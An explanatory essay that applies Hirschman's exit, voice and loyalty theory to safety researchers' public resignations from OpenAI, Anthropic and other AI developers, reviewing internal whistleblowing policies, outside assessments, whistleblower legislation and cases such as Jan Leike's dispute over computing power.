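# Exit, voice and loyalty as a framework for departures from AI developers

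## Hirschman's theory and the question it raises about AI developers

The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the theory of exit, voice and loyalty in a short 1970 book about how firms, organizations and states decline and sometimes recover. When an organization gets worse, the people who depend on it can leave (exit) or press for improvement (voice), and their attachment to it (loyalty) affects which they choose. Hirschman was thinking mostly of customers, party members and citizens, but later researchers extended the theory to employees. It is useful for studying the artificial intelligence industry, where people regularly resign from the companies that build the most capable systems and warn the public about what those companies are doing.

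Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, in a post that Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon complained that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff did understand the risks, in Coxon's account, but had persuaded themselves to join a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. Two Anthropic employees then publicly agreed with parts of this and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, the head of a team called Cognitive Oversight, wrote that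 more senior employees were more concerned.

Similar departures from both companies preceded Coxon's, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. In February 2026, CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives who were "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out". One was Mrinank Sharma, the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who wrote that the world was "in peril".

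Most of these people worked for a handful of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Its closest rival, Anthropic, makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI researchers who, according to ABC15, cited concerns about governance when they left. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build such models. The developers employ researchers to find out how the models could do harm and to prevent it. OpenAI's best-known group of these researchers was the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people until its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in 2024. Outsiders take particular notice when members of such teams resign, because the company hired them to judge the danger.

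It is less clear what outsiders should conclude from a public resignation. On the failed-voice explanation, people resign publicly because speaking up inside did not work. A researcher who thinks a company is endangering the public has good reason to try colleagues and managers first, because they, unlike newspaper readers, can change a training run or delay a launch. Someone who gives up that position, along with the salary and access to unreleased models, has presumably found that raising concerns internally was impossible or useless. Several people who left have described something like this. Fortune (2025) recalled that Leike openly blamed a lack of concern for safety at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly a researcher there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and of the growing say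 that communications and lobbying staff had over what they could publish. Sharma's letter gave no explicit reason for leaving, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quoted a line in it about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". If the failed-voice explanation is right, a public resignation is evidence about the company, and companies that want fewer of them should listen better to their staff.

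The labor-market explanation is that people resign publicly because they can afford to leave and speak out, whatever the state of internal voice. Silicon Valley has high turnover in ordinary times, as CNN pointed out, and skilled AI researchers can expect other offers. Coxon had already moved from one leading developer to its main competitor. An accountant in a weak job market who had the same quarrel with an employer might stay and say nothing, and outsiders would never learn of it. A run of resignations could therefore reflect how free dissenters are to leave, and an industry with no public resignations could be treating its critics worse. Coxon gave up equity to leave, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), but the explanation requires only that people in Coxon's position can bear such a loss while most workers could not. If it is right, the number of public resignations is weak evidence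 of whether managers listen, and a company could reduce that number by making it harder to leave.

Both explanations use ideas that Hirschman worked out for railways, schools and consumer goods, and his theory is some help in seeing where the explanations disagree.

### Decline, exit and voice

Hirschman assumed that every organization sometimes performs badly, for reasons that need not be fatal. Economists had paid little attention to such lapses because they expected a better firm to replace a failing one in a competitive market. Hirschman was interested in decline that management could repair if it noticed the problem and had a reason to act. Management learns about such problems in two ways, through exit and through voice.

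Economists emphasize exit. Customers stop buying, revenue falls, and managers look for the cause, all without customers having to explain themselves or confront anyone. But exit does not always repair a firm. If customers do not notice a decline in quality, managers get no signal, and if all the customers leave at once, the firm collapses before it can respond. Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert customers, whose departure warns managers, and inert ones, whose continued purchases pay for the recovery.

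Hirschman defined voice as any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs rather than escape from it. His examples include complaining to the manager in charge, appealing over that manager's head and campaigning to rouse public opinion, and he observed that voice ranges from faint grumbling to violent protest. At an AI developer, voice can be internal, such as an objection at a team meeting or a memo to the board, or public, such as a statement to outsiders. Public voice does not require exit. In July 2026, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

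Management learns more from voice than from exit. In an example from the financial journalist Roger Lowenstein (2025), a diner who says the hamburger is overcooked has delivered a clear message, while a diner who never comes back may have disliked the hamburger or something else entirely. A public resignation is unusual because the person both leaves and explains why, though by then the explanation is addressed at least partly to outsiders.

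Hirschman related exit and voice in two ways, and the difference affects how one interprets a resignation. He first treated voice as a residual of exit. The people who might complain are those who have not left, so the more easily people can leave, the less voice there will be. This relation implies nothing about whether those who left had complained first. He then treated voice as an alternative to exit. A member who notices the organization's decline considers whether speaking up is likely to work and, if so, puts off leaving, which makes exit a last resort. Part of the reasoning is that a member who speaks up can still leave afterwards, while one who leaves gives up the chance to speak as a member (former employees do go on speaking, but with a different audience and different leverage). The failed-voice explanation assumes this second relation, since it treats the person who resigned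 as having considered voice and found it hopeless.

There is evidence that easy exit reduces voice, some of which Hirschman reviewed in a follow-up article to the book (Hirschman 1974). A 1966 survey of residents of Columbus, Ohio, asked what they planned to do about problems in their neighborhoods. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas, and Hirschman attributed this to housing segregation, which made it harder for them to move. A study of rural Italy before the First World War found that labor militancy and the socialist vote were high in provinces that few people emigrated from, and low where many did. The groups compared in these studies differed in other respects too, and neighborhoods and provinces are not much like research laboratories, but both findings suggest that people use voice less when they can leave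 easily. By this logic, a strong job market for AI researchers should make them less likely to raise concerns internally.

### Loyalty

Hirschman used loyalty to explain why many people who could leave an organization do not. He described it as a barrier to exit and compared it to a protective tariff. Loyalty gives an organization time to recover before its members leave, just as a tariff gives a domestic industry time to become competitive. A loyal member will put up with some deterioration or turn down a somewhat better alternative, but will leave once the organization gets bad enough or the alternative gets good enough.

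Hirschman wrote that loyalty "holds exit at bay and activates voice". The first part is close to a definition of loyalty, but the second is a claim about behavior that can be wrong. Hirschman reasoned that a person who is reluctant to leave an organization and cares what becomes of it will look for ways to gain influence over it. But someone equally attached can instead decide to trust the leadership and wait.

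In his 1974 article, Hirschman strengthened the case for voice. In the book he had treated voice as a burden, because it takes time and effort, and had expected people to leave it to others where they could. The 1970 protests against the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings persuaded him that some people find speaking out rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. He therefore predicted that customers will switch brands if a food product loses its taste, but that "the presence of a health hazard will lead to voice". He added that voice is especially valuable where producers do not yet know how to supply what people want, because a complaint gives them detailed information, while silent exit gives them almost none.

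Advanced AI meets both conditions very well. The grievance concerns public safety, and Marks, quoted by Nolan, says that nobody yet knows how to align such systems dependably and that existing techniques only "nudge" a model in the right direction. One would therefore expect safety staff to speak up often and readily. This gives the failed-voice explanation some support, since people who find it rewarding to raise a danger have probably raised it before they resign. But the support is limited, because someone who values taking part in a public cause may find a post read by millions more rewarding than an internal memo, and could choose the post even in a company where memos work.

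### Neglect

A dissatisfied employee can also stay and stop trying. Farrell (1983) added this response, neglect, to Hirschman's list in *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction*. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) defined all four responses for workplace studies in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*.

| Response | What the employee does | Active or passive | Effect on the working relationship |
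|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Quits, transfers, looks for another job or thinks about quitting | Active | Destructive |
| Voice | Discusses problems, proposes solutions, seeks outside help or blows the whistle | Active | Constructive |
| Loyalty | Waits in the hope of improvement and supports the organization | Passive | Constructive |
| Neglect | Lets things slide through less interest, less effort, absence or more errors | Passive | Destructive |

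Rusbult and colleagues used "destructive" narrowly, to describe the effect on the relationship between employee and employer and on the immediate source of dissatisfaction. They allowed that a resignation might be good for the person or even for the organization.

The workplace studies also changed the meaning of loyalty. Hirschman used the word for an attachment that makes a person slower to leave and, he hoped, quicker to speak. The studies used it for a separate response, waiting optimistically and saying little. "Silent loyalty" is a better name for that response, and it keeps Hirschman's term free for the attachment. Silent loyalty and neglect can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases the employee stays and raises no objection. They differ in what the employee expects and how they work. A safety researcher shows silent loyalty if she trusts the leadership to correct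 a mistake and keeps testing models carefully in the meantime, and neglect if she has given up on the company and does the minimum until her next block of shares arrives. A company with few resignations and few complaints may have either kind of employee, or it may have nothing wrong with it.

Rusbult and colleagues tested what leads people toward each response. In one experiment, 128 psychology students read about an employee whose supervisor had started giving arbitrary and inconsistent instructions. Different versions varied several factors, including how good the job had been beforehand and how long the employee had held it. The researchers also conducted a large survey of employees and a laboratory experiment in which working conditions got steadily worse. People with more invested in a job, such as years of service or retirement money they did not yet fully own, leaned toward voice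 and silent loyalty and away from exit and neglect. People with better alternatives leaned toward both exit and voice. The researchers reasoned that a good outside option gives an employee a motive to act and a source of power when doing so.

This finding counts against the idea that easy exit weakens voice. If good alternatives encourage voice, a strong labor market should produce more objections inside AI companies as well as more departures, and public resignations could become common at a company where people speak up freely and sometimes get their way. The evidence is limited because many of the participants were students judging an imaginary job, the grievance in that experiment was a bad supervisor, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether good alternatives make people outspoken or outspoken people find good alternatives. Still, it concerns employees, unlike the Columbus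 and Italian comparisons.

### A rule for choosing between exit and voice

In Appendix B of the book Hirschman set out the choice between exit and voice as a comparison between a certain outcome and a gamble. A simplified version fits on one line. An employee should stay and speak up if

p·R + (1 − p)·D − c > A

Here p is the probability that voice works. R is the value to the employee of belonging to the organization once it is repaired, and D the value of belonging to it in its declined state. The cost of speaking up is c, and A is the value of the best alternative, usually another job. The left side is what the employee can expect from staying and speaking: R if it succeeds, D if it does not, less the cost of the attempt. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which it is worth staying to speak:

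p > (A + c − D) / (R − D)

As an invented example, suppose an employee values the company at 100 points if it is repaired and 60 if it stays in decline, values the best alternative at 80, and loses 5 points by speaking up. Speaking up is then better than leaving only if p exceeds (80 + 5 − 60) / 40, or 0.625, so an employee who thinks voice has a 50 percent chance of working should leave.

Loyalty can be added as a bonus for staying, whatever happens. If it is worth 10 points, the threshold drops to (80 + 5 − 60 − 10) / 40, or 0.375, and the same employee now stays and speaks. Loyalty is still a finite barrier to exit, because even a loyal employee who is certain of being heard does better to leave if another company's offer is worth more than 105 points.

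The rule also shows why a resignation is hard to interpret. An employee without the loyalty bonus who thinks that voice has a 70 percent chance of working will stay, because 0.70 is above the threshold of 0.625. If management then ignores a serious warning and the employee's estimate falls to 50 percent, the employee leaves, as the failed-voice explanation predicts. If management instead listens as well as before but a competitor improves its offer from 80 to 86, the threshold rises to 0.775 and the employee leaves for the reason the labor-market explanation gives. An observer who sees only the departure can tell that p was below the threshold, but not whether p fell or the threshold rose.

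An employee who stays and says nothing gets D and avoids the cost c, so speaking up beats silence only if p·(R − D) is greater than c, which with these numbers means a p above 0.125. That threshold is low, but it rises quickly if colleagues might complain instead. If they already have a 30 percent chance of getting the problem fixed, and the employee's own effort would raise the total chance to p, then p has to exceed 0.425 before the effort is worth 5 points. A loyal employee collects the bonus whether they speak up or not, so in this arithmetic loyalty discourages exit but gives no added reason to speak up rather than stay silent. For Hirschman's second claim to hold, loyal people must either look harder for ways to succeed, which raises p, or mind the cost less.

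The rule leaves out a good deal, including the value of what a person can say after leaving. It also treats the alternative as safe from the company's problems, which is doubtful when the harm would also reach people outside the company.

### From customers to employees

Hirschman's typical customer pays the firm and can walk away. A firm pays its employees, directs their work and can dismiss them, which changes several terms in the rule. Employees who speak up risk stalling their careers or losing their jobs. Managers may regard a critic as disloyal, so an employee who cares about the company and wants its leaders' trust may keep quiet, whereas Hirschman expected loyalty to encourage people to speak up. *All powerful voice?*, a paper on employment relations, argues that power underpins exit, loyalty and neglect as well as voice, and that studies of workplace voice should therefore routinely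 include those other responses.

Leaving an employer also differs from switching products. In the book, Hirschman treated exit as generally free unless loyalty stood in the way. In 1974 he admitted that he had taken this too much for granted, giving the example of a firm that has spent time and money training a supplier to make a specialized part and would have to spend it again with another. Employees are often in a similar position because they have years of knowledge that is useful mainly to one company. Switching is usually safer than complaining for a customer, but most employees know their current job and take a risk by leaving it. An AI researcher whom several companies want to hire is closer to the customer's position than most employees are, and the labor-market explanation depends on that.

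An employee's shares may gain value while the company's safety practices get worse, which can give the employee a financial reason to stay. A customer gets nothing in return when a product deteriorates. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was in commercial decline.

Departing researchers allege that their company has fallen away from a purpose it declared for itself, but not all of their colleagues see a decline. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. Hubinger and Marks accepted much of Coxon's description of the danger and stayed. An employee who believes that a less responsible competitor would take Anthropic's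 place may look at the same facts as Coxon and conclude that the company is doing as well as anyone could under the circumstances. For that employee, R and D are close together, and there is little that voice could repair.

Hirschman's model also assumes that management can correct the fault. Some of the complaints fit this assumption, such as the one about who decides what OpenAI's researchers may publish. Coxon's main complaint, about a race among several companies, fits it poorly. An Anthropic employee could persuade every manager there that the race is reckless, and the company could then slow its own work, but it could not make OpenAI or Google slow theirs. Voice would probably fail in such a case even if everyone inside had listened.

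## Channels for raising concerns inside AI companies

An employee at an AI developer who thinks a model is unsafe will normally start by telling a manager or raising it in a meeting about the launch. If that doesn't resolve the concern, some companies have an internal forum where staff can raise it with a wider group. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic lists a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety commitments. The next step is a formal report, which a compliance officer or designated executive handles under a written procedure. The most serious reports may reach the board, and the employee can also go to a regulator or legislator.

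The later steps may raise the chance that voice works (p in the rule for choosing between exit and voice) because they reach people with more power to stop a launch. They also tend to raise the cost of voice (c) because a formal report turns a disagreement with a manager into a complaint about that manager.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after criticism of exit agreements that barred former staff from disparaging the company. On January 12, 2026, it replaced the three-page document with a thirteen-page one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. It separates misconduct from what OpenAI calls AI Safety Concerns.

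| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or an OpenAI policy, or creates a health and safety risk at work | A good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society |
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in ordinary discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
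| What happens | An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule | Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgment within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances | None |

Suppose a researcher believes that OpenAI is about to release a model without finishing the tests required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI encourages her to raise this first with the people working on the launch, because such questions take a lot of context to judge. If they disagree, or if she is uncomfortable raising it there, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance exchange messages with her without learning who she is.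 Compliance then consults subject experts. They may pass the matter to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. They may also conclude that the appropriate people have already considered it, and tell her the review is over.

OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. Reviewers assess whether the company made the decision properly, not whether the decision was correct. OpenAI says employees who dislike an outcome should consider whether colleagues acted with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That standard is reasonable for a company whose experts constantly disagree, but it means a warning can pass through every step of the procedure and change nothing. If the researcher who raised it then resigned, her claim that OpenAI had overruled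 her on safety and the company's reply that it had heard her out could both be true.

The two categories also overlap. OpenAI gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI Safety Concern, but it treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. The researcher therefore has grounds for an investigation with deadlines if she alleges that her managers skipped the tests on purpose, but she gets the informal review if she alleges only that the tests are incomplete.

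OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against people for using the policy, or any action intended to discourage them from raising concerns. This includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and a pattern of isolating someone who spoke up. The policy also protects employees who turn out to be wrong, if they reasonably believed what they reported. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so it may be hard to prove that a critic's poor performance review was retaliation.

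Staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling OpenAI. The company mentions the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, among others. OpenAI does not give them the same freedom to talk to journalists. It lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, and only the appendix for the European Union mentions protection for public disclosure, in limited cases such as an imminent danger to the public.

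OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lacks some useful protections. An employee who disagrees with the outcome of a review has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board committee. The general definition of covered personnel excludes former employees, although the EU appendix includes them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, wrote in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that OpenAI does not make its promise against retaliation legally binding. Where no statute forbids the retaliation, an employee may therefore be unable to enforce that promise in court.

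### What the other companies publish

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable. Other kinds of wrongdoing fall under internal policies that the company has not released. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside vendor's platform. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. An update in early 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

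A company framework gives employees a definite standard to cite where the law has none, but the company can change that standard. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, criticized Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) for retreating from its pause commitments in the third version of the RSP. An employee who thought that change reckless would have nothing to report under the published policy as long as Anthropic followed the weakened version. Coxon's objection to the race could not be reported under the policy either, because it does not allege that Anthropic broke the RSP.

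Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies. Google's general code of conduct tells employees and contractors whom they can approach and forbids retaliation, according to FLI. Meta gives its personnel a whistleblower policy and summarizes it in a public code of conduct. It also told FLI that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, among others. xAI has said publicly that its staff can report "imminent threats to public safety" to government agencies, and gave FLI further details in a survey.

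### What outside reviewers found

With help from outside lawyers and scholars, AIWI had earlier assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU's whistleblowing directive and the principles of the anti-corruption organization Transparency International. AIWI sent the results to OpenAI, which replied that it was already working on a revision. On January 27, 2026, AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. Its reading was preliminary and did not examine how OpenAI applies the policy. AIWI listed the new deadlines among the main improvements but did not mention that OpenAI promises them only for reports of misconduct.

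FLI's review came out in July 2026 and used evidence collected up to June 3. FLI scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, which it derived mainly from the EU directive and other international standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The French developer Mistral and three Chinese companies scored 0.5 or less.

These scores are less exact than they look. FLI gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a company with a good but secret policy could do badly. It also accepted companies' answers to a survey, which is how Google came second without publishing a policy that outsiders could check. OpenAI got a zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its Integrity Line offers it. Correcting this would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But OpenAI also received full marks for prompt acknowledgment and feedback, which it does not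 promise to people who raise safety concerns. The differences among the top three are too small to show which company would listen best to a safety researcher.

FLI also recommended that OpenAI take away its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. With that power, leaders can reject an employee's concern even if the group agrees with it.

### Warnings about legal conduct

Company policies matter more because American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the legal research organization LawAI identifies section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code as the most important existing protection for employees of frontier developers. That section forbids employers to punish workers for reporting a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company, but it does not protect workers who report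 a danger that breaks no law.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that users could get its new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. It is uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who reported this to the government in confidence might have no legal recourse if the company fired them.

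Trade secret law makes the employee's position worse. A convincing warning about a model may have to include technical details that the company treats as trade secrets. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who does not suspect a violation is not protected by it.

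In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The group asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, create an anonymous process for raising concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

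OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its Integrity Line, which had opened that April, and its new Safety and Security Committee. The signatories had wanted an anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent organization, but OpenAI's own Compliance team manages the Integrity Line. Google did not comment. Neel Nanda, who signed the letter while working at Google DeepMind, still leads a research team there.

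### New laws and bills

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

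Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. (Koch also leads AIWI.) An employee's concern that a model would cause $500 million in damage and no injuries would not meet this threshold. Late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened other safeguards, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law covers staff whose work involves critical safety risks, though AIWI noted that OpenAI does not appear to restrict its anonymous channel to them. AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy does not commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires.

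A provision of the AI Act that took effect in August 2026 extends the European Union's whistleblowing directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The protection still covers only reports of illegal conduct, but the Act regulates more of what AI developers do, so a failure to assess a model's risks can itself be a breach. The directive also protects former employees and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press. It offers less protection to the many researchers at frontier developers who work in California.

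The United States still had no federal equivalent in mid-October 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees would not need to show a violation of law or a risk of catastrophe, and companies could not use contracts to make them waive these rights. To be protected, employees would have to report to the government or within the company, and Bullock and Arnold note that disclosures to the media would probably not qualify.

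In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as essential. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by October 15 the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The whistleblower protections will become law by this route only if the final text includes them.

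OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against legislation containing whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets, as The Information reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. But Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53.

### Whether management acts on reports

Anonymity and a ban on retaliation can make speaking up less risky, but AI companies release almost no evidence about whether speaking up changes their decisions. When AIWI began a campaign with *Call on AI Companies* in July 2025, none of the major developers published figures on how employees used their whistleblowing systems or what came of the reports. A year later, FLI gave all nine companies in its index a zero for measuring effectiveness, though a zero may only mean that FLI had no information. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its system and has informally shared some information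 about its use, according to AIWI. Outside the AI industry, companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen publish whistleblowing statistics every year.

Some insiders distrust the official channels. One told AIWI that using them would probably lead to "subtle, indirect consequences", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. AIWI campaigns for stronger protections and quoted only a few people, so these insiders' views may not be typical.

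Figures from the SEC's whistleblower program suggest that internal reporting can be risky. About three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their company, while 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally, as AIWI noted. The two figures describe different populations, since award recipients are a select group, but if the populations were the same, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC. Securities fraud is also quite different from a dispute over model testing. Internal reporters still plausibly face a higher risk, because a company cannot easily punish someone for a report it does not know about.

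A company's conduct can also conflict with its policy. FLI gave Meta a score of 4.7 while Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. In January 2026, the same month it issued its expanded policy, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination on her part, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether her objections played a part.

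Published statistics on internal reports would help but be hard to interpret. A small number of reports could mean that managers deal with problems early or that nobody trusts the channel. OpenAI could also record a safety concern as closed once Compliance had confirmed that the right people were making the decision, whether or not those people changed their minds. To find out whether voice works, outsiders would need to know how often an employee's warning led a company to delay a launch, add a safeguard or run another test, and no frontier developer regularly publishes that.

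## What departing employees say happened when they spoke up

Because AI companies publish so little about internal reports, the best evidence on whether managers listen comes from people who have left. Under the failed-voice explanation, each of these people objected inside the company, the company rejected the objection, and the person left because of that. The table tests this explanation against thirteen of the best-known departures between December 2020 and October 2026.

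| Person, employer and year of leaving | Main objection | What happened inside | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Too little priority and computing power for safety | Long dispute with leaders, who refused requests for chips | Voice tried and rejected |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Leaders would not handle very capable AI responsibly | He urged a change of course and saw little follow | Voice heard but judged insufficient |
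| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Limits on publishing; an unprepared industry | He advised executives and the board on the gaps | Voice heard but judged insufficient |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI, 2024 | Commercial drift and the end of her team's work | None reported | No internal attempt reported |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, 2024 | A race among companies and countries | None reported | No internal attempt reported |
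| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI, 2025 | Pressure on economic research | He objected in his farewell message | No earlier attempt reported |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | None reported | No internal attempt reported |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | None reported | No internal attempt reported |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI, 2026 | A hurried agreement with the Pentagon | None reported | No internal attempt reported |
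| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | A culture of trial and error | None reported | No internal attempt reported |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | An order to withdraw a research paper | She asked for reasons and set conditions, which Google refused | Expulsion, disputed |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security | He sent the board a memo | Expulsion, reasons disputed |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | A planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT | She opposed the launch | Expulsion, reasons disputed |

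Ten of these people clearly resigned, and only three of them have described an internal objection that came first. Of the remaining three people, two lost their jobs and Gebru may have, and all three had objected beforehand. Because these are famous cases rather than a representative sample, the proportions can't be generalized to all departures.

### Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 fits the failed-voice explanation better than any other. Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" and that they had finally "reached a breaking point". In the full statement, which the blogger Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI*, he argued that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and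 alignment. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, and he called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it publicly pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had obtained by then to the work over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never received anything close to that, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The company set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between those reviews, but its leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati,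 the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn.

The promise was vague enough to make the shortfall hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The team lasted about ten months. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 percent evenly over four years, it owed the team only about 4 percent of its July 2023 computing power by the time Leike left, and Kahn's sources did not say whether the team got that much. But they said leaders turned down requests while the team was far below 20 percent, and one of them said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

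The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, and nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If the five are right, the team lost its voice when Sutskever fell out with Altman, but the other account implies that it never had much influence, even with a co-founder and board member arguing for it.

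Altman responded to the resignation by writing that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer reply, which Kahn read as favoring tests of models under development over theoretical work on controlling future ones. They did not mention the 20 percent. Their reply suggests that Leike had lost an argument about research strategy, which can happen even when leaders listen. The refused requests are stronger evidence that voice failed, because OpenAI had publicly endorsed the team's case and still would not act on it.

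### Advice that leaders heard

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system as smart as any person). That June he told The New York Times that, before leaving, he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and put more resources into guarding against the risks of AI. Altman had seemed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change afterwards.

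Employees learn immediately from a refusal that the company won't act on their concerns, but if it agrees with them, they have a reason to wait and can learn this only from its later decisions. That would explain the gradual loss of trust that Kokotajlo described. An unnamed insider gave a similar account to Vox, in a passage that Zvi quoted, saying that trust in Altman had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

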